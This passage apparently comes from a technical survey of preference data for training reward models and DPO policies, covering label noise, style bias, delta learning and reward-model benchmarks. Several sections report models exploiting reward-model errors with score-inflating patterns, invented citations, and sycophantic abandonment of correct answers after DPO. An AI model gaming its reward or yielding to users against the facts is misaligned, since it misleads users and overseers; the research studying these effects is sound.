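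In Yeh and Li's experiments, the corrected loss gave lower average rewards than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, though removing pairs by vote improved its results on all four. Fan and colleagues had more success with their penalty on large scores, which keeps a reward model from becoming overconfident about noisy pairs. Best-of-N selection improved accuracy on school mathematics by a little over 5 points with the penalty and by 2.8 without it.

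### Correcting for length and style

None of these losses corrects a bias that labelers share, because in the data it looks the same as a preference. The developer has to identify the bias and add training data that counters it. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to be longer, vaguer or fuller of jargon. They then added pairs to the training data in which the original preferred answer was still marked as better than the rewrite, so the reward model had examples of worse answers with these features.

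The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about 4 points each for lists and flattery. The models had not overrated lists and flattery before, so training against them overcorrected. A team therefore needs some human judgments on controlled pairs before it corrects anything, to find out whether the model overrates or underrates each feature.

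### When cheap labels win

If all errors were random, cheap labels would nearly always be the better buy. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used, $1,000 pays for 769 human-labeled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. If people are wrong 15% of the time, their 769 pairs are worth 377 error-free ones. The AI judge could be wrong on almost 47% of its pairs and still match that.

Random errors alone wouldn't explain the early plateau in their results, though, while shared errors or repetitive answers could.

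Noisy preference data can still be useful for a first stage of training. When Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on a curated preference mixture, its RewardBench 2 score rose by 6.5 points. The gain was 10.4 points when they started from their web-text reward model, and 13.1 points when they started from a version of the base model with ordinary instruction training. Instruction training can therefore also be useful preparation.

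When an AI judge's labels share a bias, a small set of human labels can be more accurate than a much larger set of AI labels. Suppose the judge's choices on some kind of pair are off by 10 percentage points. An estimate from a million of its labels will still be 10 points off. The average of 25 unbiased human labels is typically off by about the same amount (0.5/√25), and the average of 100 by only 5 points. Human labels have biases too, so this advantage holds only where the reward model is supposed to predict people's judgment.

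In the PRIMEAPE figures, the judges favored the longer answer only 1.4 points more often than people did when asked which answer did what the user had requested, but 6.5 points more often when asked which sounded more natural. These figures suggest that a limited budget for human labels would do more good on questions about naturalness.

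## Which prompts and answers are worth adding

A correct label helps only with the kind of prompt and answer it belongs to, so the choice of text to label can matter more than the number of labels. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset but replaced the answers, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each version with DPO. Many models had written the original answers, and an LLM judge had ranked them. Training on these raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. In each replacement version, two models wrote the answers, and the larger model's answer always counted as the better one. Training on these pairs lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several choices of the two models. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from who wrote the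 answers and how they were ranked.

### New prompts or more answers to old ones

Hou and colleagues found that new prompts help a reward model more than further answers to existing prompts, in an experiment with 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series, they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the total to all of them. Both series range from about 55,000 to 440,000 solutions. At 55,000, the first has 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each, while the second has about 1,400 questions with 40 each.

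Each reward model selected the best of 4 or 64 answers to each of 500 test problems. Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions always led to better results, and the advantage was larger with 64 answers. A likely reason is that 40 solutions to one question repeat the same few mistakes, while a new question adds different ones. Selecting from 64 answers also makes it more likely that the reward model will choose one with a mistake it hasn't seen before.

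This experiment used labels that marked each solution right or wrong, not preference pairs. A team can check extra solutions against an answer key for free, but each new comparison of, say, two condolence letters needs a judgment. If every pair costs the same to label, a team can spread its pairs over more prompts at no extra cost, so the case for new prompts should be at least as strong for preference data.

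Adding prompts on a subject doesn't always improve the policy on that subject, though. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes tests that combined 50,000 pairs from a general mix with 50,000 from a single subject. Adding coding prompts made the policy worse at coding. The team's explanation is that a prompt's subject doesn't determine how its two answers differ. Two answers to a coding prompt, for example, may both work and differ only in how tidy their comments are.

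### Answers from the model being trained

Training a reward model constrains only the score differences between answers that someone compared. Many scoring rules can fit those comparisons equally well but score other answers differently. Suppose the models that wrote the training answers cited a source only when they had the fact right. A reward model could then learn to reward citations instead of accuracy, and no comparison in the data would correct it. It would give high scores to a policy that invents citations.

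On-policy answers, which come from the model being trained, would include the invented citations, and a careful labeler would rate those answers lower. But the model changes during training and may pick up new behaviors, so its old answers gradually become less useful. This is one reason to collect preferences in several rounds.

Reward models trained on one model's answers can work to some extent on another's. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on answers from the GLM family of models, then used them to choose among answers from a Llama model. Choosing from more answers usually gave better results, as it did with GLM's own answers. The exceptions were graduate-level science questions and programming.

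On-policy answers have a further advantage in DPO, which directly adjusts the probabilities of the answers in the dataset. Training on a pair that contains a mistake the policy often makes will make that mistake less likely, while a pair of answers the policy would never have written can help only indirectly. In Tülu 3, adding answers from the starting model produced a better policy than using answers from other models alone.

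However, on-policy answers aren't essential. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) trained the same starting model as the Tülu 3 team on the same prompts, but with answers written entirely by two small Qwen models. The resulting policy did about as well as the one trained on the Tülu 3 mixture. On-policy answers also take more work, because each new policy needs new answers and new labels, while a public dataset already has both.

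### How far apart the two answers should be

When two answers are almost equally good, the label is close to random. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the pairs whose answers scored similarly. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, used it to score both answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by score difference. They then trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90% of pairs and used those models to train policies.

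The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the better answer in the test data. The last row is for a policy trained directly with DPO, where a DPO model measured the gaps.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset | Share kept in the wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
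| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried several subset sizes and reported the best, but the random subsets had the same advantage. Keeping too few pairs usually made results worse, and Lin and colleagues suspect this is because the preference in the remaining pairs was too simple.

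The filter seems to work mainly by removing unreliable labels. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest.

The team also offers a mathematical argument, which is weaker. Let p be the probability that a person prefers the answer labeled better. A single label treats p as 1, and the resulting error in the loss for that pair is

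error = (1 − p) × score gap

Lin and colleagues average the squares of the two factors separately and conclude that pairs with a high and consistent p are best. But in the Bradley–Terry model, p depends on the score gap, so the error is 0 for an exact tie, rises to 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3. By this measure, near ties do little harm. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on random errors but not with the reason given for the filter.

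Other experiments provide evidence against simply removing pairs with narrow gaps. Yeh and Li got worse policies when they removed the narrowest-gap pairs from UltraFeedback, and Asghari and colleagues needed fewer labels when they chose pairs whose outcome their reward model could not predict. A narrow gap can mean that the answers are equally good, or that the reward model hasn't yet learned the difference between them. Pairs of the second kind are among the most useful to label, but a filter based on an early reward model discards both kinds.

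### When the widest gap stops helping

A common way to make preference pairs without human labels is to sample several answers to each prompt from the policy and score them with a reward model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The gap between their scores widens as more answers are sampled. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 answers and about 6 with 400.

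Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether DPO works better when the best and worst answers are chosen from a larger set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers to 805 instructions. The length-adjusted win rate was 23.8% before training and 45.2% after training on the best and worst of 5 answers per prompt. It was 46.9% with 20 answers, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

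To find better pairs, they took seven answers to each prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of four starting models. The table shows some results for the Llama model with 400 answers per prompt.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
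|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Lowest score | 42.0% |
| Highest score | 2 standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| Highest score | Average | 48.2% |
| Highest score | 2 standard deviations above average | 28.4% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 2 standard deviations below average | 50.7% |

The rejected answer should therefore be clearly worse than the preferred one, but not the worst of hundreds. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because the widest-gap pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. The very worst answers are probably broken in some obvious way, and a policy learns little from avoiding mistakes it makes once in 400 tries.

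One practical rule is to use the worst of 5 answers as the rejected answer and the best of as many as the team's budget allows as the preferred answer. With this rule, performance rose with the number of answers up to 200 for three of the four models, while the fourth declined slightly after 100. The rule depends on the reward model's ability to recognize the best answer, and the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks that use LLM judges.

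### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

The preferred answer may not have to be good. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a model can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if it could already write a better answer than either. They call this the delta learning hypothesis.

They first tested this with a quality that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 such sections per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three sections over those with two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. DPO had taught the model to write more sections without teaching it how many to write. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three sections,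 it barely changed.

The team then turned to general answer quality. For each prompt in the Tülu 3 mixture, a small model wrote the preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer. No judge compared the two answers. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks for the resulting policies and for the models that wrote the preferred answers.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Writer of the preferred answers | Trained policy |
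|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 mixture, judged by GPT-4o | Many models | 63.0 |

The starting model improved even when trained on answers from a model that scored 11 points lower. The method also saved about $10,000 on GPT-4o judgments. GPT-4o relabeled the best of these datasets and agreed 80.5% of the time that the larger model's answer was better. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9.

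An analysis of a simple classifier shows how this can work. The classifier's weights form a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, and a perfect classifier's arrow points in the true direction. Each weak teacher's arrow is part truth and part error:

teacher = a × truth + error

Training toward the better teacher and away from the worse one moves the student along the difference:

(a of better − a of worse) × truth + (error of better − error of worse)

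The first part always points the right way, however weak both teachers are. In a model with many weights, the second part is usually almost at right angles to the student's errors, so it does little harm if training stops early enough. Geng and colleagues prove that the student then improves with high probability. The proof covers most pairs of teachers, but a pair of language models may be an exception if they differ in systematic ways unrelated to quality.

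The team made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and GPT-4o rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Training on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than it was before training. In those pairs, even the rejected answers were much better than the policy's own.

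Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to step-by-step reasoning about mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*. Using stronger writers for the preferred answers hardly affected mathematics scores but steadily improved results in science and coding. An LLM judge also rated the reasoning in each answer, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in rated quality worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

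They also paired solutions from a single model in every combination of right and wrong. All four combinations improved the policy, even when the wrong solution was labeled as preferred over the right one. Average mathematics scores rose from 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. The team concludes that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. But it is not obvious why the wrong solutions would be better reasoned, so some of the gain may come from DPO training itself. Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a similar test, and their policies got slightly worse.

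### What happened in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 used delta learning in both its reasoning and its ordinary chat models. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter development model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, while training the same model to imitate the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5. DPO did lower the score for following precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2. After later reinforcement learning, the model still scored higher if it had been trained with DPO first (74.1 versus 71.9, in one run of each).

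For the chat models, the team first tried to modernize the Tülu 3 method with a better judge and better models to write the answers. This gave no improvement because the new models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. The team then made sure that weak models wrote some of the answers to every prompt, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The new pairs worked clearly better than the older data, and combining them with delta learning pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

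Scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 delta learning pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising at that point. The team therefore chose the dataset size by experiment, as it would any other training setting.

Training on delta learning pairs can have a serious side effect, making a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter chat model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. The rate was 35% after DPO on only the delta learning pairs, and 0.6% when those pairs were reversed.

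Only 4% of the examples in the data have more than one turn, and the team found none in which the assistant wrongly gives in. But Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO seems to pass on whatever distinguishes the two models. Across 15 pairs of models, the log of the ratio between their rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Testing the two models that wrote the pairs would therefore have caught the problem, whereas checking the pairs one by one would not have.

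Curci and colleagues give a general reason to avoid a fixed pair of models. Suppose the larger model uses a list in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. The presence of a list then predicts the label with an accuracy of

1/2 + 1/2 × |0.7 − 0.3| = 70%

Adding more prompts does not change this. In practice, the stylistic cues can be much stronger. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones for one pair of models. A model's style predicts the label less well when many models write the answers and each model's answers win on some prompts and lose on others. Using nine models without a judge improved the average result for three of the four policies that Curci and colleagues trained, but the results still fell well short of those from judged data.

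### Whether reward models and policies need different pairs

These studies disagree on several points, and it matters that some trained reward models while others trained policies directly. Both losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so training can lower both scores together. This doesn't affect a reward model, but in DPO it makes both answers less likely, and the policy writes something else. Geng and colleagues saw this with the pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and its nearest rivals, and suspect that it caused the harm. A reward model could probably learn from the same pairs safely, and it needs some close comparisons because best-of-N often has to choose between two good answers.

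But the difference can't explain most of the disagreements. Lin and colleagues' filter helped both kinds of training. Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues both used DPO, yet one team matched the results of judged data using a single pair of models, while the other fell far short. They trained different policies and used different pairs of models, and neither paper isolates which of these mattered. For DPO, *Olmo 3* recommends using the worst answer as the rejected one, while *Finding the Sweet Spot* advises against it. These recommendations may not actually conflict, because the worst of a few answers is very different from the worst of 400.

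None of the delta learning experiments trained a separate reward model, so it is unclear how well one trained on such pairs would work. It might learn mainly to recognize the larger model's style, and a policy could then get high scores by copying that style. Further training on human rankings, as with POLAR, might correct this.

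## Whether a better reward model trains a better assistant

Most comparisons of preference datasets measure how often the resulting reward model picks the better of two answers, but not what kind of assistant results from training on its scores. Training a new policy to test every reward model would be slow and expensive, so developers rely on reward-model benchmarks. The case for better preference data therefore depends partly on whether these benchmarks predict how good the finished assistant will be.

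### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the first of these benchmarks, takes its pairs from 23 sources. Some pairs contrast working code with a buggy version, and others test whether a reward model can identify requests an assistant should refuse.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 leading models. The second uses questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. A language model answers each question 32 times, and the reward model has to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The wrong answers are the language model's own mistakes, so they resemble those a reward model has to score during policy training. Always choosing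 the longer answer is right only 46% of the time on this part, and 31% of the time on its coding questions.

RM-Bench tests whether style sways a reward model's choice between two answers, which may differ by only a few words that introduce an error. The best open reward model of 2024, with 70 billion parameters, chose correctly 80% of the time when the styles matched, but 54% of the time when the wrong answer had the better style. JudgeBench tests only whether a reward model can pick the correct answer to a difficult question.

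*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to find the one right answer among four. Some prompts add a constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Others, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. For these, the reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. This matters because a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" could train an assistant to name red every time.

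The table shows accuracy percentages from Liu and colleagues. The Skywork model is the experimental version that was also trained on pairs with reversed labels.

| Benchmark | Best open reward model of 2024 (70 billion) | Experimental Skywork model (8 billion) | LLM judges combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE, user votes | 64.2 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
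| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 83.4 | 87.8 |

The experimental reward model averages 88.6 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 86.2 for Skill-RM, a more recent judge. The experimental model's 79.8% on user votes may be close to the highest score possible, given how often people disagree. Language models that reason before answering have an advantage on questions where a judge can work out the solution. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, got all of JudgeBench's coding questions right, while the experimental model got 86%. On knowledge questions, the experimental model led by 80% to 68%.

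### Gains that stayed on RewardBench

Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other tests did not consistently improve. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench and averaged 60.1 on six other tests, while RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.9 on RewardBench and averaged 62.2 on the others. Across all 31 models, RewardBench scores still correlated positively with scores on the other tests, so RewardBench is useful for identifying weak reward models but not much help in choosing among strong ones.

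Leaked test questions may have raised some scores. If a preference dataset contains a benchmark's prompts, a reward model trained on it may have seen which kinds of answers to them count as better. There is evidence that public datasets contained such prompts. Liu and colleagues searched their collection for text shared with benchmark prompts, with a script that developers had already used to remove RewardBench material from earlier preference datasets. About 23% of the matches were false alarms, which implies that the rest were real. It is unclear how much the overlap raised scores.

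Another kind of overlap can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. Many reward-model benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests used to evaluate finished assistants. A reward model that has learned those prompts may do well on the benchmark and train a policy that does well on the assistant test, without being better in general. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also checked that none of their prompts appeared in 20 widely used assistant tests. Frick and colleagues can replace their user votes with new ones at any time, because people keep voting on Chatbot Arena.

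### Checking the benchmarks against trained policies

Frick and colleagues trained copies of one language model with different reward models and had people vote on the resulting assistants' answers on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce assistants that people liked less. But these scores were close together, so small differences in what the reward models had learned could easily reverse the order. The result doesn't mean that improving a reward model's RewardBench score makes the assistants trained with it worse.

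The team used the same experiment to find out which of PPE's measures best predicted the votes. This makes PPE better supported by evidence than a benchmark that nobody has compared with trained policies. But a measure that predicts the votes well for one starting model and a limited set of reward models may predict them less well for other models.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, they describe the scores more cautiously as a helpful signal. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse policy if the two came from different original language models. They therefore advise against simply picking the reward model at the top of the leaderboard.

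### Policies trained with stronger reward models

Liu and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with older and newer Skywork reward models. The table shows the policies' average scores on four tests in which LLM judges grade answers to open-ended requests. The second column gives each reward model's average on the seven reward-model benchmarks.

| Reward model | Reward-model benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
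|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction training only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reward models with higher benchmark averages improved both policies more. The 27-billion-parameter model scored higher on RewardBench than the new 4-billion one (94.3 versus 93.4), but the smaller model trained better policies. Both of the best policies also scored slightly above the instruction-tuned versions released by Meta and Alibaba, which averaged 40.2 and 51.2.

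The benchmark averages did not predict how much the policies would improve. Replacing the old 27-billion-parameter reward model with the new 8-billion one added 14.6 points on the reward-model benchmarks, but only 3.3 points for the Qwen policy and 6.5 for the Llama policy. The oldest reward model was based on Llama, yet it improved the Qwen policy by 5.9 points and made the Llama policy 1.6 points worse, so a reward model evidently does not always help a policy from its own model family.

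This is good evidence that curated preference data can improve an assistant, but the comparison may favor the new reward models. Liu and colleagues took the prompts for policy training from their own pool of preference data, so the new reward models may already have learned from answers to those prompts. Language models labeled some of that data and also graded the final answers, so the policies may have learned preferences that the labelers and graders shared.

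Training a reward model on WorldPM's forum votes first also led to better policies. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the policies' scores on Alibaba's in-house tests.

| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
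| Coding | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |

The paper summarizes these gains as 4% to 8%, which fits only the first three rows. The gains were 2.1 points on Arena Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval, but both policies already scored above 90 on these two public tests.

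Whether more preference data improves an assistant can also depend on who judges it. Wang and colleagues used versions of WorldPM from different points in its training to pick the best of 256 answers. Later versions picked shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million forum pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only which answer people would prefer and in practice favors long ones, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

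### Why best-of-N gains more than training

Hou and colleagues measured how much of a reward model's benefit carries over to the policy trained with it. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 50.7 over five benchmarks before PPO, and the table shows its average afterward.

| Answers per prompt during training | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
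|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four answers per prompt. Generating 16 answers per prompt instead of four added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one. Another algorithm, GRPO, gave averages within 0.3 points of these.

Using the same kind of reward model to pick the best of N answers improved results on reasoning tasks much more than policy training did. Best-of-N has an advantage in this comparison because it generates N answers to every test question, while the trained policy generates one. Still, Hou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that policy training could make better use of the reward model.

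Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. This may be partly because larger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve. A reward model may also judge a more capable policy's answers less accurately, but that can't be the whole explanation, because larger policies gained less even with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

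A larger reward model didn't help with everything. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general conversation, the smaller reward model trained better policies. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted noise in the preference labels. If so, a developer who moves to a larger reward model may also need cleaner labels.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, reports a similarly modest benefit from policy training. The trained policies did only about as well as the starting model did when a reward model picked the best of five of its answers.

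### More prompts for the same reward model

Hou and colleagues also trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose steadily, but most of the improvement on benchmarks came early. Shen and colleagues added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million, but the policy did no better overall than with the original set. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

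Unlike new preference pairs, new prompts for policy training add no information about what people prefer. They come without answers or labels, and the reward model only scores the answers the policy generates. More prompts give the policy more to train on, but also more opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors. New preference pairs can correct those errors.

Shen and colleagues found signs of such exploitation. Their reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant they were equally good. The reference was a known solution if there was one, and otherwise the best of several answers from the starting model. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that had inflated their scores.

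They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, where the policy still had something to learn and exploitation was less common. A policy trained on these and the original set kept improving until step 4,000, while one trained on the original set alone leveled off at around step 2,000. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

The team also found that putting coding and mathematics prompts early in training helped. With both changes, a model of about 150 billion parameters scored 67.6 in human evaluation, compared with 64.4 for the same model trained the usual way on the original prompts.

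How long training kept raising test scores depended on the source of the reward. When a program could check the answer, for example by running code, scores rose throughout training. When the reward model could compare the answer with a known solution, they rose until about step 2,800. For other tasks, such as creative writing, they peaked at about step 2,100. These other tasks depend most on learned preferences, so better preference data could plausibly keep their scores rising for longer, although Shen and colleagues did not test that.

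### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little among the answers the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy can write only two answers to a prompt, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Then

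reward variance = p × (1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))²

A policy might write two answers, A and B, equally often, where A is better. One reward model gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, and another gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, so both are 100% accurate. But the variance of the reward is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 with the first model and 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16 with the second.

In reinforcement learning, the push toward A is proportional to

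p × (1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

This value is 0.025 for the first reward model and 0.2 for the second. With the same training settings and no divergence penalty, the policy takes eight times as long to reach any given probability of writing A when trained with the first reward model as with the second.

A less accurate reward model can therefore be more useful at first. Suppose the second reward model ranks the answers correctly on 80% of prompts and incorrectly on the other 20%, always with a gap of 0.8, and that the policy learns each prompt separately. The average push toward the better answer is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.12, almost five times that of the perfectly accurate model. But after enough training, the policy will give the worse answer on a fifth of the prompts, whereas the accurate model would eventually have trained it to give the better answer on all of them.

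In this example, multiplying the first model's scores by eight would solve the problem, and developers often rescale scores. But rescaling helps less when a reward model mainly separates answers that the policy rarely writes. Such a model might score gibberish at −1 and every fluent answer between 0.45 and 0.55. A weak policy that often writes gibberish would improve quickly, but a fluent one would improve slowly. The best reward model can therefore differ from one policy to another.

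Razin and colleagues proved that as the average variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. They then tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback answers. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

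| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which the team built to have high accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gains best, with a correlation of 0.94.

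Accuracy matters more as training continues. With imperfect reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and could eventually fall. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but not on the policy's own answers gave poor results and tended to encourage exploitation. This is a problem for public benchmarks, which mostly use answers from other models. A developer choosing a reward model could learn more by labeling some of its own policy's answers and checking both how accurately each candidate ranks them and how widely it separates their scores.

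Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This may be why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results better than they predict reinforcement learning results.

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for every policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score produced the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true quality.

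## Whether more approval data brings a model closer to what people want

A preference label records which of two answers someone approved of at the time. The labeler may want different things from the other people who will use the assistant. People also sometimes approve of an answer they would reject if they knew more or had longer to check it. More labels make a reward model better at predicting approval, but they don't necessarily solve either problem.

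### Why forum votes stopped helping on matters of taste

WorldPM is the largest test of data volume so far, and it found that more data did not improve predictions of subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues used three test sets: votes by Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's comparisons by trained annotators, and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness. As the training data grew to 15 million forum pairs, the loss on these sets soon leveled off or rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

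Their explanation is that the forum votes and the test labels reward different things, such as brevity in one case and detail in the other. To check this, they separated style from content. For each test pair they calculated

adjusted gap = α × (score gap) + β × (style difference)

The style difference covers length and the number of lists, headings and bold phrases, each with its own β. The values of α and the βs were chosen to fit the test labels as closely as possible, so a reward model no longer scored lower for not matching a labeler's taste for long or heavily formatted answers.

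With this correction, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the Arena votes and HelpSteer2, though not on GPT-4's judgments. More training data still brought no improvement. Style therefore helps explain why larger models had seemed no better, but not why more votes didn't help. Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

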